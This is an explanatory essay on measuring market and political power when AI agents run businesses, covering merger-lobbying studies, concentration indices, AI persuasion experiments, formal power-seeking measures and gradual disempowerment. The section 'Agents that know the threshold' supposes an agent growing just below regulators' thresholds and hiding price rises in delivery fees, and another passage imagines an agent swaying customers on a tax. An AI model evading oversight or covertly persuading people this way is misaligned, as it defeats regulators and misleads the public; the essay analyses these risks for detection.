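A firm can use its profits to pay for political influence, and a larger market share gives it more reason to do so. Suppose ten equal sellers of household goods would gain a total of $5 million a year from a ban on foreign websites, and a campaign for the ban would cost $1 million. Each seller would gain $500,000, so none would pay for the campaign alone. A seller with 40% of the market would gain $2 million, so it could pay for the whole campaign and still profit. The ten equal sellers might share the cost through a trade association, but each would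 be tempted to let the other nine pay.

Zingales listed several conditions that affect how strong the circle is, including campaign finance laws, the state of the news media and the independence of prosecutors and courts. A 40% market share could therefore bring much more political influence in one country than in another.

### Lobbying after a merger

The most direct test of the argument looks at what firms do after they merge. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, start with a model of why a merger might lead to more lobbying. (Prat is the economist who proposed attention shares.)

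Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs them $1 a unit to supply. The first unit would sell for $11, and each further unit lowers the price by $1. They compete as in Cournot's model and together earn $22.22. If a rule against imports raised the price that customers would pay by $1, their joint profit would rise by $4.67. A merged firm would earn $25 without the rule and gain $5.25 from it. The rule is worth an eighth more to the merged firm because two competing firms pass more of the gain on to customers.

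In the model, firms have to compensate a policymaker for the harm that the rule does to everyone else, and stronger protection costs disproportionately more. When two rivals merge, the new firm buys more protection than they did, and total lobbying rises by more than a quarter according to the model's formulas.

Cowgill and colleagues examined about 12,000 American firms and groups of firms from 1999 to 2017. A merged firm usually has more political spending than either of its parts did, even if nothing else changes. They therefore added up the spending of firms that would later merge, from the start of the data, and checked whether the total rose after the merger. They also controlled for the firms' combined revenue.

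After the average merger, lobbying spending rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or about 15% to 35%. Campaign contributions rose by $4,000 to $10,000, but this increase was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Mergers also made firms 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points more likely to set up their first in-house lobbying team, a large change given that only 8% of firms lobbied at all at the start of the period. Firms that set up such a team lobbied in 87% of the remaining half-years.

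The increase was larger when the merging firms were in the same industry. This supports the model, because a merger between a kettle maker and a bank creates a bigger firm without removing a competitor. But firms choose when to merge. If a company buys a rival and hires lobbyists because it expects new regulation, the merger didn't cause the lobbying. To reduce this problem, Cowgill and colleagues also used economy-wide merger waves, and got similar results. They found little sign that firms had increased their lobbying beforehand to get the merger approved.

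The study is fairly good evidence that losing a competitor makes firms try harder to influence politics. It doesn't measure whether they succeed, and it covers only mergers. A seller whose agent wins customers from nine rivals might have the same motive to lobby, but it might also be too busy growing to do so.

### A leader that no longer needs protection

More market power could also reduce what a firm pays for political help. *Market Competition and Political Influence* (Callander, Foarta and Sugaya, 2022) models two firms that compete year after year while a self-interested policymaker decides whether to protect the leader. She can impose a technical standard that only the leader can meet, which drives the other firm out of the market. In return, the leader gives her a share of its gains.

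At first, the two kinds of power reinforce each other, as Zingales argued. Suppose the leader earns $6 million a year with a competitor and $10 million without one. Protection from competition is worth $4 million a year, and a policymaker who gets half of that receives $2 million. If the leader's technology then improves so much that it would earn $11.5 million with a competitor and $12 million without one, protection is worth only $500,000 and the policymaker's share falls to $250,000.

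The policymaker wants to prevent this, so once the leader is too far ahead, she removes the protection and lets the other firm catch up. The leader foresees that and stops improving its technology just before that point. In the main version of the model, the market ends up with a protected monopoly that invests no more than a monopoly with guaranteed protection would, and typically less.

Political payments can be a misleading measure of power. In the example, the payment falls by seven eighths just as the leader becomes hardest to challenge. The model leaves out a great deal, including voters and officials who care about the public, but its main point probably holds more widely. A firm pays for political help when it needs it, and one with an unbeatable product may need very little.

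### Rich industries that barely lobby

*Testing Political Antitrust*, by McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), provides the strongest evidence against a simple link between economic concentration and political influence. They compiled nearly a million records of lobbying of the US federal government from 1999 to 2017. They found no positive correlation between a sector's economic concentration and the concentration of its lobbying, and in some versions of the analysis the correlation was negative. Concentrated sectors also did not spend a significantly larger share of their revenue on lobbying.

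Revenue is also a poor guide to spending. The table uses their figures for revenue in 2017 and average annual lobbying over the whole period:

| Sector | Revenue | Lobbying per year | Lobbying per $1 million of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | $8.7 trillion | $48 million | $5 |
| Construction | $2.0 trillion | $19 million | $10 |
| Finance and insurance | $4.3 trillion | $341 million | $79 |
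| Manufacturing | $5.6 trillion | $730 million | $131 |
| Information | $1.6 trillion | $281 million | $178 |
| Utilities | $0.6 trillion | $139 million | $241 |

Wholesalers had 15 times the revenue of utilities but spent about a third as much on political influence. One likely reason is that regulators often set the prices of electricity and water, so utilities have more to gain from politics.

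Individual firms show the same gap between wealth and political activity. In an average year, only about 39 of the 100 firms with the highest revenue were also among the 100 that spent the most on lobbying. Lobbying rose with a firm's revenue, but less than proportionally, and the largest firms in a sector followed the same pattern as the others.

Small industries can also lobby effectively. Agriculture accounted for just 0.3% of lobbying expenditure, but the farm lobby has a reputation for great strength. McCarty and Shahshahani point out that farmers might get what they want for little money because nobody organises against them. If so, low spending could be a sign of power.

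These results and the merger study can both be right. McCarty and Shahshahani compared whole sectors, and "manufacturing" includes both kettles and aircraft, so a change in one market would hardly affect the sector's figures. Cowgill and colleagues followed the same firms over time. They also found that trade associations and the rest of the industry spent more after a merger, which could increase total lobbying without making it more concentrated. But that doesn't explain the finding that concentrated sectors spend no larger a share of their revenue on lobbying.

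A report by Economic Liberties, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, found that dominant firms lobbied more as their industries became concentrated. The report covers only internet companies, pharmaceuticals, and oil and gas, which all have a lot at stake in politics, so it is weak evidence about the economy as a whole. It may be a better guide to AI companies than to the wholesale trade, because governments are still deciding how to regulate AI.

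Market power seems to be one of several causes of political activity. An analyst who knew only a market's HHI could not tell how much its firms lobby, let alone whether their lobbying influences anyone.

### What spending records leave out

An investigator could instead measure political influence directly, starting with money. In their federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. By these figures alone, Meta would have several times the combined political influence of two of the leading AI laboratories. Meta's revenue that year was about $200 billion, so it spent roughly $130 on lobbying per $1 million of revenue, less than the average for the information sector in the table.

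Much larger sums go to election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It opposes strict state regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards.

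Adding the two sums gives $145 million of "AI money", but the two groups want different things and may partly cancel each other out. A total can therefore rise while the industry's influence on a particular law stays the same. Influence can also grow while spending falls. Suppose one developer spends $5 million supporting a licensing rule and its rival spends $4 million opposing it. If they merge, they no longer lobby against each other, and $1 million might be enough to get the rule, compared with the $9 million they spent before. Cowgill and colleagues mention such conflicts between rivals as a case in which a merger could reduce lobbying.

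Spending records measure how much effort a firm puts into influencing policy, but not whether it succeeds. Economists have found that lobbying can benefit firms, but the benefit of each dollar depends on how strong the opposition is and whether the official already agreed. A firm might spend $10 million and lose, or get what it wants without spending anything because officials fear it will move its jobs abroad.

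Lobbying disclosures also miss some attempts to gain influence. The Sling, in a reply to McCarty and Shahshahani's study, argues that wealthy people and companies can instead fund academic research or lawsuits, which the disclosures rarely include. McCarty and Shahshahani partly anticipated this objection, citing evidence that firms tend to use different methods of influence together, so a firm that lobbies little is probably not spending heavily elsewhere. But that evidence compares lobbying with campaign donations, so it may not apply to funded research.

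Access to officials is another possible measure of political influence. Some governments publish lists of ministers' meetings, and an analyst could count how often each AI company appears, since each meeting is a chance to persuade. But the minister may have called some of those meetings to complain. A company that asks only for what the minister already wants may look influential without changing any decision, like Robert Dahl's "chameleon", a legislator who predicts how each vote will go and sides with the majority. The lists also leave out informal conversations and former company employees who now work in the ministry.

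It would be more useful to compare the minister's position before and after the meetings and check whether the company's wording appears in the final rule. Even then, the minister might have changed her mind because of an election or a scandal. Equitable Growth's *New research suggests connections between market concentration and the exercise of political power in the United States* recommends that competition authorities use qualitative evidence alongside statistics. A company's internal emails about what it asked for and expected to get could show more than the number of meetings.

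### When a government depends on its supplier

A company may be able to influence a government without lobbying if the government can't work without its product. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) describes the ways a government can acquire a language model. Renting one through an API is the quickest and requires almost no hardware, but it can make the supplier hard to leave. Adapting an open-weight model gives the government more control, and training its own gives it the most but costs far more. Many governments combine these methods. France and Germany, for example, have announced a partnership with the European companies Mistral and SAP to provide AI systems for public administration.

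The value of a contract is a poor measure of how much the buyer depends on the supplier. A tax office might pay $3 million a year for an agent that answers its letters, which would hardly affect the supplier's market share or Lerner index. The pivotal supplier test measures dependence better, because its index divides the amount of work others could do by the amount needed. If the office received 200,000 letters a month and the agent disappeared, staff and other suppliers might be able to answer 70,000 in the first month, giving an index of 0.35. They could answer 180,000 a month after six months (0.9) and 240,000 after a year (1.2). The supplier's bargaining position would therefore be strong in a dispute that lasted weeks but weak in one that lasted more than a year.

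Outsiders can seldom calculate this index. Lu and colleagues mention OpenAI's contracts with the American and Australian governments, but say that the details of such contracts are often secret and that more probably exist than the public knows about. A government could calculate the index for itself by switching the agent off for a day and measuring how much work stopped.

Governments and AI suppliers also depend on each other. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop certain restrictions on military use. The Defense Department was to phase them out over six months, which suggests that even a very powerful customer needs time to replace a supplier. But the order also shows that a government may prefer to go through that process rather than accept the supplier's terms. A low index therefore indicates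 that a supplier has leverage, but doesn't guarantee that it will win a dispute.

A supplier may also gain information. As Akimitsu explains, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in 2019 that states can use central positions in economic networks to cut others off and to gather information from whatever passes through the network. A company that processes a ministry's letters could be in a similar position if it can read them. The index for pivotal suppliers measures only the threat of being cut off, so an investigator would also have to find out what data the supplier can see and keep.

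### Influence by the agent itself

So far, people have used money or contracts to influence other people. An AI agent could also persuade people. Suppose a town plans a $2 tax on every parcel, and the imaginary seller's owner has told her agent to protect the business. The agent could hire a lobbying firm. The records would then name the seller as the client, regardless of who decided to hire the firm. The agent could also mention the tax to customers who ask about their kettle deliveries.

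Researchers have good evidence that AI systems can persuade people in conversation. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere report that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are especially useful evidence because they measure behavior, while many persuasion studies measure only stated opinions.

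In an earlier study, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about political issues. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods had a larger effect than tailoring arguments to each person. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A model's size or its developer's market share is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive the model is, and an update or a new instruction from the deployer might quickly change its persuasiveness.

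Experiments like these come close to measuring Dahl's *M*. Suppose the agent discusses the parcel tax with a random half of 100,000 customers and doesn't mention it to the rest. If 43% of the first group and 40% of the second then oppose the tax, *M* is 0.03, and the agent has changed about 1,500 minds. At 10 cents a conversation, this would cost $5,000, or a little over $3 for each person whose mind changed.

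None of this would appear in the usual records. The customers buy nothing extra, so the seller's market share and prices stay the same. Nobody pays a lobbyist, meets an official or donates to a candidate. The $5,000 is indistinguishable from the seller's other computing costs. A lobbyist who wanted to reach 50,000 people would have to hire staff or buy advertising, which leaves invoices, but the agent already talks to those people every day.

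Experiments may still exaggerate the effect. People who have agreed to discuss politics with an AI system may listen more patiently than a customer asking about a delivery. Opinions can also return to what they were within weeks, and an agent working for the tax's supporters might undo much of the change. An investigator would need to measure opinions again after a month and, if possible, compare how people voted in places where the agent did and did not raise the subject.

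A tester would also need to find out whose influence it was. The tester could tell one copy of the agent that the tax would hurt its seller, and another that the tax would hurt the seller's rivals more. If the first copy argued against the tax and the second argued for it, the agent would be serving the seller. If both argued against it, and so did copies working for businesses that don't send parcels, the cause would more likely be the developer's training, whether or not the developer had intended that effect.

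The same test would work inside a government. Lu and colleagues observe that officials increasingly trust the output of language models when making public decisions. If a ministry asks an agent to summarise the arguments for a parcel tax, which argument the agent lists first may affect the decision more than a meeting with a lobbyist would. To measure this, the ministry could give randomly chosen officials summaries by different models and compare the officials' recommendations.

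## Combining the measures in one assessment

A competition authority might count how many kettles an AI agent sells, while a ministry tests how much the agent influences its officials. Neither result shows what the other measures, so to judge the agent's overall power, an assessor has to take several measurements and decide what they mean together.

### One agent at three stages

Suppose an assessor examines the imaginary seller's agent at three stages. At stage 1, it runs one of the ten equal sellers of household goods. At stage 2, copies of it run seven of the ten, for seven separate owners. At stage 3, it works for a single owner who has 5% of each of 200 markets, including household goods, and it also advises public officials. Stage 3 is another way the agent's power might grow, rather than a continuation of stage 2.

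The 200 markets make up the whole economy, and each has sales of $1 billion a year. Goods that sell for $100 cost $60 to supply, and every firm could supply a fifth more than it does. Each copy at stage 2 gives the profits of the other six sellers a weight of 0.25. The figures for officials and lobbying are also invented. An asterisk in the table marks a reading that depends on a further assumption.

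The adjusted HHI treats sellers run by the same model as partly one firm. A residual supply index below 1 means others couldn't replace the agent.

| Measure | Stage 1: one seller of ten | Stage 2: seven of ten | Stage 3: 5% of 200 markets, advice to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each owner's share of household goods | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Share of household goods the agent runs | 10% | 70% | 5% |
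| HHI, household goods | 1,000 | 1,000 | 928 |
| Adjusted HHI, household goods | 1,000 | 2,050* | 928 |
| Lerner index | 0.40* | 0.40* | 0.40* |
| Each owner's earnings above marginal cost | $40 million* | $40 million* | $4 billion* |
| Share of the whole economy the agent runs | 0.05% | 0.35% | 5% |
| Residual supply index, household goods | 1.08* | 0.36* | 1.14* |
| Residual supply index, officials' work | none | none | 0.35* |
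| Change in officials' recommendations (Dahl's *M*) | 0 | 0 | 0.10* |
| Reported lobbying | $0* | $0* | $0* |

The owners' shares, the HHI, the Lerner index and the owners' earnings do not change between stages 1 and 2. Four readings change, but only if the assessor knows that the seven sellers use the same model. At stage 3, the owner's share of household goods and the HHI are lower than at stage 1, as if competition had increased, although the agent now runs a hundred times as much of the economy.

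The Lerner index rises later than the adjusted HHI, if it rises at all. The adjusted HHI passes the American threshold of 1,800 when the last of the seven owners signs up. If the seven agents wait a year before raising the price from $100 to $110, the Lerner index doesn't rise from 0.40 to 0.45 until then. At stage 3 the index may never rise, because the agent can keep its prices in line with everyone else's indefinitely.

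The share of the economy rises at both later stages, but 0.35% is too small to cause alarm, and it doesn't include the agent's advice to officials. Reported lobbying stays at zero even when the agent changes one official recommendation in ten.

Some readings also belong to different holders. The residual supply index of 0.36 at stage 2 assumes that all seven sellers stop supplying at once. If each copy places no weight on the others' profits, none would hold back stock to help the others, and each seller's own index is still 1.08. But the developer could switch off all seven on the same day, so the 0.36 describes the developer's position even if the agents never cooperate. The earnings belong to the owners. An assessor who attributed all of this to the agent would fail the test of identifying the right holder.

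### The AI Power Disparity Index

One way to combine such readings is to turn them into a single index. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) propose one in *The AI Power Disparity Index*. Following Dahl, they treat power as a relationship between two actors, A and B, and describe it along six dimensions:

- the bases of A's power, meaning the resources A can draw on
- the means by which A uses them
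- the scope, or the range of B's actions that A can affect
- the degree to which A changes the probability of each action
- the cost to A of exerting influence
- the cost to B of complying

For the agent and a ministry at stage 3, the base might be the officials' trust, and the means might be the order in which the agent lists arguments in a summary. The scope is the officials' recommendations, on a parcel tax for example, and the degree, which is Dahl's *M*, is 0.10. A summary costs a few cents to produce, and the officials save time by accepting it.

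Kim and colleagues follow a 2008 handbook on composite indicators by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It recommends ten steps:

1. Develop a theoretical framework.
2. Select the data.
3. Fill in missing values.
4. Analyse how the indicators relate to one another.
5. Put them on a common scale.
6. Weight and combine them.
7. Test how far the results depend on these choices.
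8. Return to the data to see which indicators drive the result.
9. Compare the index with other indicators.
10. Present the results.

Kim and colleagues have worked only on the first step, so their index has no scores yet. For the remaining choices, they recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own until the answers settle. Anonymity is especially useful here because some panelists would have power over others. Someone from a small charity, for example, may hesitate to contradict a company that funds research in the field.

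The index would also rate four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Kim and colleagues call this list a starting point and expect to divide the groups further. But their definition of power covers only relations among human actors, and they say they want to capture the power of the people who shape algorithms rather than the power of the algorithms themselves. The imaginary agent could therefore appear in the index only through its developer, and its spread from one seller to seven would hardly change the technology sector's score. The shop owners don't fit neatly into any of the four groups.

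Kim and colleagues also admit that some indicators would be rough; for example, a count of press releases might stand in for an actor's ability to set the political agenda. They call it futile to look for one absolute number for an actor's power over everyone else, since the dimensions may not be comparable. They would publish ratings for each pair of actors and a written report alongside the overall profiles, so their proposal already moves partway from a single index to a set of separate measures.

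### How weights decide the ranking

There are practical reasons to combine the measures into a single number. Kim and colleagues say the HHI and the Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education, have shaped policy because they make a complicated subject easy to read. If an assessment reports eleven separate results, a company can quote the most flattering one and its critics the worst.

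But combining the measures into a single number requires weights, and nobody has a good way to choose them. There is no rate for converting a percentage of kettle sales into a change in what officials recommend. The next table takes three readings from stages 2 and 3 and, for each reading, scores the higher of the two values as 100 and scales the other in proportion.

| | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
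| Share of household goods the agent runs | 100 | 7 |
| Share of the economy the agent runs | 7 | 100 |
| Change in officials' recommendations | 0 | 100 |
| Index with equal weights | 36 | 69 |
| Index with weights of 60%, 20% and 20% | 61 | 44 |

With equal weights, the agent is nearly twice as powerful at stage 3 as at stage 2. If control of a single market gets 60% of the weight, the agent is more powerful at stage 2. The order changes when that weight reaches about 51%, and a panel of experts could easily choose a weight above or below that.

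Equal weights don't solve the problem, because the index also depends on how each measure is scaled. Suppose the assessor scores each reading as a percentage of its theoretical maximum, where the maximums are an entire market, the entire economy and an *M* of 1. The three scores are then 70, 0.35 and 0 at stage 2, and 5, 5 and 10 at stage 3. With equal weights the index is 23 at stage 2 and 7 at stage 3, so the ranking reverses again.

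The handbook's seventh step would reveal this, and an index could report a range instead of one figure. Some comparisons need no weights. For example, stage 2 is at least as high as stage 1 on all three readings, so every set of positive weights ranks it above stage 1. A profile of separate readings keeps these comparisons and leaves undecided those that depend on the weights.

An authority still has to decide when to act. It could investigate whenever any one measure passes its threshold, so that low lobbying figures could not offset control of 70% of a market. This rule produces more false alarms. If ten measures each have a 5% chance of giving a false alarm in a given year, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is about 40%. That rate is tolerable if the authority first responds by asking a few questions, but not if it responds with a fine.

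A profile is also easier to organise if its readings are grouped by what they are evidence of. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs divide the danger into three parts: AI lets a few actors acquire power, they use it to disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can reverse it. Market shares are mostly evidence of acquisition. For example, Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026, but that figure doesn't show whether anyone else has become powerless. At stage 3, the change in officials' recommendations is evidence of influence over them, and the residual supply index over several years would be evidence of entrenchment. If other suppliers could take over all the officials' work within a year, the reading of 0.35 would be a serious but temporary weakness.

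The profile could include measures of the agents themselves. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes whether someone has an agent, how good it is, and how many copies they can run. Market share doesn't capture these differences, since two sellers could each have 10% of the market even if one had a single basic agent and the other had a thousand copies of a better one. The paper cites studies in which a more capable company agent consistently got better deals from a weaker consumer agent. Counting agents could therefore give earlier warning of economic power than counting sales, although idle copies give their owner little power.

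*The Agentic Economy* (2026) already uses separate indicators, drawn from public statistics, for AI investment, adoption by firms, robots, the energy needs of computing and shifts in employment. Its calculations include concentration ratios and the HHI. The study makes no causal claims about AI. Its indicators are better suited to showing how far agents have spread than who controls them.

### Calculating power directly

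All of these readings are indirect, because they look for traces of power in sales, prices and other people's behaviour. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the definition of power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and turn it into a formula. Their agent moves between a finite number of situations, called states. A goal assigns a reward to each state. For every goal, they work out how much reward the agent could collect from its present state *s* if it followed the best possible plan, and then they average over many goals:

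POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the total reward from the best plan, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the present state. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward the agent already has. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of reward that arrives one step later. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

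Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its present state has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. If it can choose between two states and stay in either, it gets the higher of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With *n* such states, POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1). If each state stands for a permanent deal with a different supplier, going from one possible supplier to nine raises the agent's POWER from 0.50 to 0.90, but adding ninety more raises it only to 0.99.

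The result depends on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to be switched off, an agent that is already off has the highest POWER. They deal with this by swapping the rewards among the states in every possible way and checking which state has the highest POWER in most cases. That works for proving general theorems, but an assessor scoring a real agent would still need to choose a list of goals and decide how much each counts, which brings back the problem of weights.

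The best possible plan is also a misleading standard for any real agent. In Turner and colleagues' lottery example, some plan has the reader buy the winning ticket, but that does not mean the reader has the power to win. They therefore offer another version of the measure, based on the best plan the agent knows. One of their examples has five final outcomes, with random rewards between 0 and 1. An agent that knows nothing about how to reach them has a POWER of 0.50. This rises to 0.75 once it can reliably reach three of them, and to 0.83 once it can reach all five. An update to the seller's agent could therefore increase the agent's power before anything changed in the market.

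An older measure, empowerment, does not depend on goals. It is the maximum information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about what happens next. When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. If the seller's agent can choose among eight prices that lead to eight different levels of sales, it has 3 bits. If it can also print parcel labels in 1,024 colours, it gains another 10 bits, even though the colours matter to nobody.

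Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove a general version of this objection in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. An assistant that tries to maximise a person's empowerment may give her many useless options instead of a few that would let her achieve every goal she might have.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead count the goals a person could attain:

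individual power = log₂ (sum of *C*^ζ over all goals)

*C* is the probability that the person would attain a goal if she pursued it, reduced if attaining it takes a long time. The exponent ζ sets how much reliability counts. Suppose one shop owner can attain two goals for certain, while another has an even chance of attaining each of five. With ζ at 1, the first has 1 bit of power and the second has 1.32. With ζ at 2, the first still has 1 bit, but the second has only 0.32. Heitzig and Potham argue that ζ should be greater than 1, because a choice between two certain outcomes gives more power than a choice between two coin tosses, and they favour 2. Their choice is reasoned, but raising ζ from 1 to 2 reverses the ranking of the shop owners, as the weights did.

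The measures often disagree even in very simple settings. Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors compared empowerment, goal attainment and a third measure, of how much a person's behaviour reveals about her goal, in small random environments that had neither of the faults they had identified. The scores were correlated, but the measures agreed on the best state only about half the time.

### Why a whole economy is out of reach

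If each of ten sellers can choose among 100 prices, there are 10²⁰ possible combinations, even without counting stock, customers or other markets. Calculating POWER exactly would require knowing what each combination leads to. Turner and colleagues also assume that the agent can see the complete state of its world, whereas a seller doesn't know its rivals' costs. Their theory doesn't yet explain when one agent's gain in POWER reduces another's, which is what an assessor most wants to know.

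Heitzig and Potham's measure allows for people who make mistakes, but computing it requires a model of how the world works and a model of how people would behave under each possible goal. For the household-goods market, that would mean predicting how millions of customers would react to prices they have never seen.

Researchers have made more progress with estimates from an agent's own records. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained a program to compare an agent's actions with later events in written transcripts. They tested it on small grid puzzles and an 81-position Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate the right answers directly. The correlation between the estimated and true rankings ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. In web-browsing and tool-use tasks, agents with higher estimates also tended to perform better.

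This method could flag important moments in the seller's records, such as the day its agent signed an exclusive contract for the most popular kettle. But Song and colleagues measure the influence of the choices an agent actually makes. An agent that always made the same choice in the same situation would score zero, because its choices would carry no information. If it charged $100 every day but could have charged anything from $60 to $150, the estimate would not include that unused power.

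An assessor can still apply the underlying idea on a small scale by counting each year how many suppliers, carriers and AI models the seller's owner could switch to within a month. A fall from nine to two would show that the owner was losing options, even without a formula for the rest of the economy.

### Measuring what people lose

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on human work and cooperation. If AI systems gradually replaced that work, people could lose influence without any system trying to seize it. Two rough measures of how much the US economy still depends on people are labour's share of GDP, about 60%, and consumer spending's share, about 70%.

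"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes several economic measures, including AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. For culture and politics, it suggests tracking how much widely read material AI produces and how complicated laws become. It also proposes monitoring AI's part in activities that turn one kind of power into another, such as lobbying.

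Some of these measures would be hard to define. If the seller has sales of $100 million and pays $500,000 a year for its agent, AI's share of the business could be 0.5% if we count only the fee, or 100% if we count every sale the agent arranged. The fraction of decisions made by AI would be close to 100% at all three stages, although the agent's reach differs enormously between them.

A more basic objection, raised in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, is that many proposed measures don't separate uses of AI that give people power from uses that take it away. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they might still get exactly the programs they wanted. A shop owner who hands pricing to an AI may gain time for decisions she cares about more. Kulveit and colleagues list this distinction among the research questions they leave open.

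The objection is convincing against using adoption as a measure by itself. Adoption data can still show where to look for a loss of control, because an owner who hasn't delegated any decisions can't have lost control of them to an agent. To find out whether people have lost power, the same article suggests asking them, checking whether they can predict what the system will do, and planting errors, like the absurd prices on the seller's weekly list, to see whether they approve everything automatically.

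According to a reply to the article, planted errors mostly reveal the failures that testers expect. An official might notice a bad recommendation and still approve it, because rejecting it would make her responsible for the outcome. The test would then classify her as attentive or inattentive, although the problem was her employer's incentives.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some direct evidence from a large-scale analysis of real conversations with AI assistants. Some users appeared to carry out complete scripts that an assistant had written for personal decisions, and some treated the assistant as an authority. In user feedback data, the potential for disempowerment increased over time, for uncertain reasons. The study concentrates on individuals, partly because they are easier to study than society. An assessor at stage 3 could use a similar method to measure how often officials copy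 the agent's recommendations unchanged.

Such readings can't simply be averaged into a measure for society. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human agency from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that the score requires value judgments and doesn't specify how influence is distributed. A score of 0.5 could mean that everyone has lost half their influence or that half the population has lost all of it. Heitzig and Potham's total penalizes inequality, so some losses to one person can't be offset by any gain to an equally powerful person. Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors suggest comparing how often people achieve their goals with how often they would do so by chance. For shoppers, those rates might be 80% and 10%, and a shrinking gap would be a warning. But the gap would stay wide if the agent had persuaded people to want whatever it was selling.

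The greatest weakness of all these measures may be that they reveal a problem too late. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control might escape notice until people have already given up their authority, and calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Repeating the same tests every few months would at least give later assessors earlier results to compare with.

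### Agents that know the threshold

The authorities publish their guidelines, so an agent can find out what they measure. If the imaginary seller takes share equally from its nine rivals, the HHI passes 1,800 when the seller has about 37% of the market. An agent told to avoid attention from regulators could stop at 36%, then use its spare cash to take 36% each of the toaster and lamp markets. It could also keep the price of a basket at $100 and add a $5 delivery charge without incurring any extra cost. An assessor who used the listed price would still calculate a Lerner index of 0.40, although the true figure would be 0.43.

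If a larger share would harm customers, the threshold has worked when an agent stops at 36%. The problem arises when the agent shifts its growth to something that nobody measures. Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressure for such shifts to increase with the value that a limit sacrifices, and think that companies may hand authority to AI regardless of the rules.

A single index with published weights is especially easy to get around, because the agent can reduce whichever component it needs least. If the index includes reported lobbying, the agent can stop hiring lobbyists and argue with customers directly. Separate readings make this harder, since lowering one doesn't offset a high reading on another. An authority could also run its tests at random times and look for growth that stops just below a threshold while the seller still has plenty of stock and cash. It should publish the rules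 that lead to penalties, so that firms know what the law requires, but it needn't publish everything that leads it to ask questions.

Even perfect thresholds would apply only to what the records contain. Resources that an agent takes without a sale leave no market record.

### Who holds the data

No single organisation has the information for a full assessment:

| Reading | Data needed | Who holds them |
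|---|---|---|
| Market shares and HHI | each firm's sales by product | sellers, online marketplaces, payment companies |
| Lerner index | the cost of one more unit | sellers |
| Share the agent runs | which model runs each firm | sellers, developers, cloud companies |
| Adjusted HHI | how copies treat one another's profits | whoever can test copies with their instructions and memory |
| Residual supply index | capacity, stocks and delivery times | sellers, suppliers, carriers |
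| Influence on officials | randomised trials inside ministries | governments |
| Owner's control | approval records and responses to planted errors | owners |

Kim and colleagues want an interdisciplinary group to update their index regularly, ideally within an established project such as Stanford's AI Index. The group could collect public figures and run surveys, but it couldn't force a developer to hand over its customer list. Competition authorities can often demand documents during an investigation, but they would need a reason to open one, and the public figures for household goods at stage 2 wouldn't provide it.

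The most valuable missing item is probably a list of which firms use which model, because all four readings that change between stages 1 and 2 depend on it. A developer knows its direct customers, but some sellers rent their agents through another software company, and the developer may see only that company's name. If the seven sellers run downloaded copies of an open-weight model, the developer may not know about them, and the assessor would have to ask each seller.
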